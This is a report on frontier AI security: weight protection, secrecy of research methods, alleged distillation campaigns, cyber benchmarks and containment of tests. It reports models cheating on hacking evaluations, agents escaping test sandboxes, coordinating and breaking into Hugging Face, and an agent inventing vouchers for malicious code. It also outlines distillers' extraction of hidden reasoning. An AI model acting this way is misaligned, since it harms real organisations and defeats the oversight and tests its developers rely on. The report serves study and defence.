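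They also acknowledge other weaknesses. Incoming data may contain hidden instructions or poisoned examples meant to corrupt a model, and no known filter reliably catches those made by a skilled attacker. The company's own security chief would certify the buildings, and they question whether that certification means much without government inspection.

The biggest restriction is that the SL5 network contains nothing the public can reach. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, so its most valuable use of them is internal. Because the network serves no customers, the problem of customers' output doesn't arise. A company that makes its money by selling access to its best model would have to keep a second copy somewhere less secure, and a state would attack that copy instead.

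### Whether it can be done

RAND said in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It expected SL5 to need help from the national security community. Much of that help is hard to buy. Government agencies know which attacks other states are using, which suppliers they have infiltrated and which job applicants have worrying contacts. According to Gekker and colleagues, government vetting can examine an applicant's finances and foreign contacts in depth, and lying to investigators can be a crime. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough for SL5. The strongest American network encryption devices are also available only to the government and its contractors.

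Government methods don't fit AI companies well, though. In *Security*, a talk given while the task force was getting started, Thiergart (2025) said that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that many key engineers aren't US citizens. Strict need-to-know rules would also take up too much research time, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

Sceptics doubt that any company can protect model weights it uses every day from a state that makes stealing them a top priority. They expect companies to reject the measures that would work, such as complete isolation and strict control of suppliers, and adopt weaker versions under the same names.

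There is some historical support for the sceptics. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days and reportedly got into isolated facilities through their suppliers. But a thief has to get a very large file out, whereas Stuxnet only had to get a small program in. An output limit and a sealed room make getting the file out much harder, even after a successful break-in. These measures are less useful against sabotage, which Thiergart expects to become a stronger motive as rival countries' models catch up.

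The sceptics are probably right about a model that serves millions of customers. Its machines have to be online, its legitimate output is enormous, and thousands of copies run at once. The sceptics' case is weaker for a model used by a few thousand vetted people inside an isolated network, though nobody has yet built such a network for a frontier model and let a good team attack it. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could keep serving a model to users at all under SL5, and the draft standard doesn't settle that for public services.

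The dates are another reason for doubt. Gekker and colleagues describe a "five-plus-year timeline" for SL5, which would end in 2031 or later if counted from publication. The task force's target is two or three years earlier. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the work was already about three years late, and wanted much of it done within one to two years.

A company can reasonably start the slow parts now without being sure that SL5 will succeed. Asking a chipmaker for better security features, or choosing a site where shielded rooms will fit, doesn't require researchers to work under SL5 rules today. Most of this work also helps at SL4. The case is weaker for spending that helps only against OC5 operations, such as rebuilding all software in-house. A company could delay that spending until it has a model it is willing to keep away from customers.

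## Protecting research methods and stopping copying through the public interface

Physical isolation and slow network connections can prevent the theft of a 2-terabyte file of model weights. They offer much less protection for a training method, which a researcher can explain in a conversation, or for a model's behaviour, which customers see in every answer.

### Methods that fit in a conversation

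In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), improve training itself. Others refine a trained model or cut the cost of running it. The term excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

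Between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by half about every eight months. At that pace, a thief who obtained a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. A criminal gang without chips and engineers could do little with the methods except sell them. But a rival developer could keep reusing them, so it might value them more than any one model's weights.

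Even very valuable methods can be easy to steal. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that the idea behind the transformer is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Thirty-eight come from the earlier framework. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
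- reading over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
- learning from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has seen

Spies have used hidden listening devices for decades. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers hid them in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. A microphone in a research meeting could pick up a complete method, though it would be nearly useless for stealing model weights.

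AI coding assistants are another way for code to leak. If an assistant can read a company's entire codebase, it may suggest code from a project that the user isn't allowed to see. The company can prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it, though the assistant will then have less code to draw on and be less useful.

### Dividing up what people know

RAND mainly proposes compartmentalisation, which means splitting the methods into groups and letting each employee see only what their job requires. The study sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each aimed at the attack class of the same number.

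| Level | Main additions for research methods | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI systems for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; logs of transfers between them; no personal devices | Noticeable |
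| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access; soundproof rooms; approval of travel and publications | Likely to reshape the organization |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings; staff confined to one compartment; government-style clearance; no remote work; possibly housing on site | Severe |

A company can choose different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. It can't neglect the weights, though, because they reveal some of the methods used to make them.

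RAND illustrates the levels with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, she asks her manager, and the other team sends a summary. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and an alert is raised because the two teams have never exchanged anything before. At ISL4, two people have to approve it, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her as the source if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and someone carries the summary to her team on a disk.

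In this story the summary always answers Chen's question. Real research involves follow-up questions, and at the higher levels each one would require repeating the whole procedure. The summary might also leave out a detail that only Chen would have recognized as a mistake.

The 20 experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worth the lost productivity. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded and soundproof rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. RAND counted only one participant with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study is better evidence about what spies can do than about how much research the measures would prevent.

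### Hiring, publication and outside review

ISL5 restricts the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, for example the United States. Thiergart warns that many key engineers aren't US citizens, and this is a bigger problem for protecting methods than for protecting weights. A company can let a foreign engineer work on a model through an interface that hides the weights, but an engineer can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. Some candidates will also refuse a job that requires them to report their relationships or get permission to travel.

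Employees who leave a company take their knowledge with them. Exit interviews and confidentiality agreements help against deliberate theft, but former employees may not realise that something they know is secret. Strict security rules may therefore increase the risk they are meant to reduce if they make staff unhappy enough to leave.

At ISL4, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive methods. Keeping these methods secret can make other companies' models less safe. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole the technique before publication could have made all its later models more useful and better behaved. Publication gave all developers the same benefit, including those whose models would otherwise have followed instructions less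 reliably.

Outside safety reviewers have a similar problem. To judge whether a training method teaches a model to hide its intentions, they need to see the method itself, because a company's summary may omit the troubling part. ISL5 bars routine sharing with foreign governments, so Britain's AISI could not regularly examine an American developer's most sensitive methods. A developer could reduce the conflict by creating a compartment for reviewers, who would read the material on its premises, or by keeping methods that matter mainly for safety at a lower level. RAND's framework allows this because it lets each company decide which methods to protect.

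### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation requires no contact with the developer's staff or internal machines. A typical project goes like this:

1. The copier collects tasks in the areas it wants to improve, such as software bugs or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It discards bad answers. With code, for example, it can run each program and keep those that work.
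4. It trains its own student model on the rest, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more likely.
5. It may then have the student attempt new tasks and use the teacher to grade them.

Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, are especially valuable because they show the student model how to reach the answer. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

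Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, while distillation transfers only selected skills and requires a student model already capable of learning them. Khaleej Times notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects measures against distillation to slow Chinese labs' intermediate releases, which depend on post-training. Chan thinks limits on remote computing power would greatly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

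Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the saved exchanges with the teacher model contain little about either subject. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost everything, but Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in the conclusion. The copier can also delete any refusals from the training data, so the student may gain these abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests.

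### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, Anthropic had much larger figures. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

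| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu in China) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

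The totals shouldn't be added to the earlier ones because the periods partly overlap. They also don't show how many training examples each company obtained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

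Attribution is difficult because the companies mostly reach Claude through proxy services, or "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Some accounts in the pools Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account alone doesn't identify the company behind it. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and patterns in account metadata, then tries to trace groups of accounts to one organization. The content of the requests can also help identify the company. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly asked Claude to write the software for its distillation project. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check most of them because Anthropic holds the account records.

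Others have made similar accusations. VOA reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning about copying from American developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

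The advisory supports the accusations, but some of its details are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet both came out after that. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but neither shows how much distillation contributed to any model's performance. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot describes traffic mainly to its Opus models and doesn't mention Fable.

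Reuters found independent evidence in over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. According to Khaleej Times, they show that distillation from American models has become a mainstream industrial practice in China. The documents support the general claim but don't confirm Anthropic's figures for particular companies.

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. That leaves open whether Moonshot used the accounts Anthropic describes. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

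China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations twice. In July, it said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). In September, it responded to the advisory by describing distillation as a neutral and common technique (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It also called American companies' geographic restrictions on customers unfair and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers.

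### Defences and what they cost

A developer can start by checking its customers' identities. Anthropic may require proof of identity when there are signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Honest customers who are flagged also have to hand over personal documents. The check is weak against stolen API keys because the key's account belongs to a real customer.

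Rate limits, which cap how much each account can use, make large campaigns harder by forcing them to use more accounts. Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A daily cap of 100 requests per account would have forced it to run about 30,000 accounts. But Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. No usable cap would stop that, and a strict one would interrupt programmers whose AI agents legitimately make hundreds of requests a day.

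Developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory, including constant use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A business that runs agents overnight can show some of the same signs. Even correct detection may not end a campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

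The agencies also recommend changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. A developer can limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style or silently switch the user to a weaker model. This makes the data less useful without revealing which accounts the copier needs to replace, though the agencies say copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer unknowingly gets worse answers, which could be dangerous for someone writing medical software. Silent changes are easier to justify after a developer has confirmed the abuse.

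Hiding the reasoning traces protects the most valuable part of the answer. Users see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic's system returns a coded reference that lets the model use the full version later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek carried these references into new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that the reasoning depends on. This restriction gives developers less flexibility, and hiding the traces makes it harder for customers and outside researchers to check how a model reached its answer.

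Filters that recognize extraction attempts have to be very reliable because a copier can keep trying new techniques. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the company used the techniques that got through in a larger campaign. If a filter stopped 99.9% of 12,000 techniques, the copier would still have 12 that worked.

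Strong safeguards at one developer may drive copiers to another. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because the safeguards degraded its results, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Sharing warning signs would help developers respond together. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began doing this in 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But the companies are competitors, and Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic believes antitrust rules limit what they can tell each other. They would also need to share warning signs without revealing what innocent customers asked.

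### Conversation logs bought from someone else

A copier can avoid most of these defences by buying conversations that other people have already had with the model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such conversations from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services between Claude and its users. Some proxy services also save and sell conversations, often without their users' knowledge. Anthropic suspects that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service to collect conversations.

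The users whose conversation logs are later sold to a copier may be real people with ordinary questions. They pass identity checks, stay within rate limits and show no coordinated behaviour. Their prompts don't ask Claude to reveal its reasoning, so filters don't flag them, and the developer has no reason to alter the answers. The copier buys the logs after the conversations are over, and the sale takes place outside the developer's systems. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that this makes it hard to halt distillation entirely.

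Hiding reasoning traces still works, since an intermediary can't sell text that it never received. Developers can also forbid intermediaries from reselling conversations, audit the largest ones and cut off those that break the rules. But every audit adds cost for legitimate applications, and a small service may sell its logs without anyone finding out. A copier that buys logs can't choose the questions and may have to sort through many conversations to find useful ones.

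### Whether distillation is theft

The developers' strongest complaint is about how the copiers got access. Using stolen payment cards and API keys is wrong whatever the copier does with the answers, and opening accounts under false identities is ordinary fraud. American developers have also spent enormous sums on their models, and a rival that trains on those models' answers (distillation) avoids part of that cost. Anthropic doesn't object to distillation itself, and says leading labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

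The case is weaker if the copier pays for an account and breaks only the terms of service. Khaleej Times states that distillation is not illegal. The model's answers also differ from a stolen file because the developer sold them and still has the model.

American developers' own conduct makes their complaint less convincing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Music publishers are also suing it over song lyrics, with one claim covering more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic argues that training on such works was fair use, an American legal exception that allows some copying without permission. A company that defends training models on other people's writing without a licence needs to explain why its own model's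 writing deserves more protection.

One possible answer is that a model trained on many books doesn't usually replace any one of them, while a distilled model may compete directly with its teacher. Authors and musicians dispute the first claim, since AI can produce text and songs that compete with theirs. China's charge of double standards is less persuasive when American companies distil open-weight Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude.

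The US and Chinese governments may be closer on distillation than their public statements suggest. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert campaigns that amounted to such theft. As of mid-October, Washington had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Governments could agree to punish the use of stolen credentials and fake identities without settling who owns a model's answers, but such an agreement might not cover a company that bought its logs from a willing seller.

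## Measuring how much a model helps attackers

Testers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to exploit known software flaws or attack a simulated company network. They can also compare people who have its help with people who don't, or study the attacks that criminals and states have carried out with AI. These methods measure different things, and a model can look much more dangerous on one than on another.

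### Known flaws as test questions

Most hacking benchmarks use flaws that somebody has already found. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same attack doesn't crash a repaired version of the program, which should show that the model used the right flaw. In ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, the model has to go further and make the target run code that the model chose, as a real intruder would.

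Such tests are simple to score and repeat but soon become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a Stanford University warning that tests meant to last for years now last for months.

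Testers may not know the maximum possible score. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the full attack, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had at some point produced a correct answer for 78% of the tasks, all but 198. The creators' estimate may have been too low. Some of those answers may also have come from an easier route, because OpenAI's scoring didn't check whether a model had used the intended flaw.

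Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, CAISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5 looking up solutions online three times and o3 once. By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that METR couldn't confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks because the model tried to cheat so often. A tester who misses the cheating overstates the model's skill at the intended task, although a model that breaks in to get the answer key has also shown some hacking skill.

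### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A real intruder has to find a way through many machines, and may fail even if each step is easy. Testers therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to complete a whole chain of attacks by itself.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports results from two ranges. On the 32-step network attack that AISI later gave Kimi K3, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show how often they would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for attacks.

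AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or slightly less than a threefold increase each year.

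Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't say by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. On the ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks the models would have done better with more, which a well-funded attacker could supply.

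The choice of test also affects comparisons between models. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. On short tasks alone, GLM-5.2 would have looked about three months closer to the leading models.

CAISI combines the results of several tests into one score, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Another 400 points would raise a model's chance from 50% to about 91%, or from 5% to about 34%. When CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had to estimate the score from the 41 Chrome flaws alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

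Developers report their own results in system cards and similar documents published with new models. Epoch collected several scores on CyScenarioBench, a test built by Irregular in which models attempt complete attacks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the scores are comparable across companies, which is unusual because developers often run the same test with different settings. A model that completed no runs may still have completed most of the steps in one, and a person could do the rest.

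### Epoch's review of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, most outsiders couldn't test it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that nobody could tell under what conditions the model had found flaws or how much people had helped it. That June, Epoch published a review of the public evidence, which treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

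The evidence on exploiting flaws is fairly strong. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. So there was almost certainly a jump, though its size is uncertain.

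Epoch found two likely reasons why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some early tests used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a better model could not score much higher.

Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws, because no good public benchmark existed. Instead, it counted serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

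The curl project, which maintains a heavily audited tool for transferring data, offers a partial check because it had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Giving an old and a new model the same code and budget would be a better test than counting reports.

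The jump in exploitation is worrying for defenders even if the model finds few new flaws. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and a thief with such a model could use the flaw to attack them during that time.

### People with and without the model

None of these tests directly measures uplift, the extra harm a person can do with a model's help. To measure it directly, researchers would need to give similar people the same task and let only half of them use the model.

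Trials like this are rare for hacking, partly because they are slow and expensive. Suppose 20% of novices can complete an attack unaided and 40% can with the model. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each person worked for 20 hours, the trial would take 3,200 hours of participants' time. At the pace AISI measured, the model might be out of date before the results came out.

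A trial would also have to compare the model with what attackers can already use, such as search engines and open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders as well. A model that doubled the success of both novice attackers and ordinary security teams could be worth releasing, but a trial with attackers alone wouldn't measure the benefit to security teams.

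### Attacks on record

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. It had told the model it was doing defensive work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

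If staff time is the limiting factor, the same staff could in principle run five times as many attacks when AI does 80% of the work, and ten times as many when it does 90%. The remaining human share matters so much because halving it doubles the number of attacks they could run.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. The table covers the main hacking cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

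| Attacker | Targets | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably linked to the state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had detected; people chose each target | Email from at least eight organisations, a drone vision system's software kit and over 300,000 identity records |
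| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one theft of login tokens from over 40 organisations, which took 34 hours | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another firm |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations in several countries | Searched for new flaws around the clock and scouted networks | Student records from an education company; over a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
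| One French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped write an exploit | Internal access to at least 14 |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Ran and checked many attacks in parallel | Stole one AI vendor's keys but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

The activist's success rate of one target in three is weak evidence about attackers in general, because Anthropic chose these cases for being unusual. The cases do show how much one person can now attempt. The activist also built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records.

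None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Most relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, though the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites. Most of the harm came from doing ordinary work faster and against more targets at once, which an exploit benchmark hardly measures.

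### The company as its own witness

Anthropic is the main source of information about these attacks, and it has an interest in how they look, since a serious attack makes its model seem powerful and disrupting one makes its safeguards seem effective. Outside researchers complained about the 2025 disclosure because Anthropic had published no technical traces they could check. Its estimates of AI's share of the work are also hard to verify, because only Anthropic can read the conversations and it hasn't explained how it calculates the percentages.

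The 2026 disclosure is easier to check because Anthropic published some of the internet addresses and domain names the attackers used, which other companies can look for in their own records. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also independently described the Russian-speaking group's attacks on hotel guests. Google, another developer, also found signs that AI had helped attackers exploit a zero-day that got around a second login check, according to The Verge Today's *Google ai zero day exploit stopped* (2026). It was the first such case Google had seen, and Google didn't think its Gemini model was involved.

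This makes it hard to dismiss the attacks as publicity, though it doesn't confirm how much of each attack the AI carried out. Anthropic also sees only what attackers do with Claude, not what they do with open-weight models on their own machines, so the record probably understates how many attackers use AI.

### Tests that reached real companies

Hacking tests usually run with some of a model's safeguards switched off. In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that models being tested had attacked real organisations.

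OpenAI's case was the most serious. During an ExploitGym evaluation in July, its models exploited unknown flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers. Agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another and divided up the work. In those notes, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the agents gained nothing from the rest of the intrusion.

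OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. The company rebuilt it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

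The other developers' cases began with access that was already open. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says Meta disclosed on 5 August that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). All of these incidents took place in tests run by Irregular.

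Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google to a single scenario. The firm had asked models to help a dishonest employee steal data from an invented company, but the company's name matched a real web domain, and somebody had left internet access on by mistake. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. So the disclosures are evidence of one faulty test much more than of three separate failures.

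AISI had a different problem, because it had deliberately turned on internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that tested Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

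A publicity stunt is unlikely, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour, and AISI is a government body that sells no models.

### Faulty tests or badly behaved models

Irregular says its incidents show nothing notable about any model's behaviour, because the real website was poorly protected and the models thought it was part of the exercise. Anthropic partly disagrees. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blames the test setup but also describes two faults in its models. The models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

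The comparison with Gemini supports Anthropic's view. According to Google, Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company, while Claude carried on in several cases under the same faulty conditions. The comparison covers very few cases, and Google hasn't said which version of Gemini was involved. But if the setup were the whole explanation, all the models should have behaved alike.

A model's behavior also depends on its instructions and the software around it. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it added those used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring for customers, but somebody who stole the model could run it without them. Newer models are not necessarily better behaved. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did, this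 time in simulations.

Google argued that it didn't need to disclose its incidents because Gemini had stopped and done no harm. It made them public only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which researchers report flaws for a reward. The comparison is weak, because companies that run bug bounties invite people to attack them. State laws may not require disclosure either. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites the view that even the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't be reportable under the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

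### How testers now contain their tests

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new rules, which it also follows itself. A test under these rules runs roughly as follows:

1. The tester seals the environment. The only outside connection is to the model being tested, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
2. Under close human supervision, the model tries to escape from the environment, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester then fixes any weakness it found.
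3. The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it.
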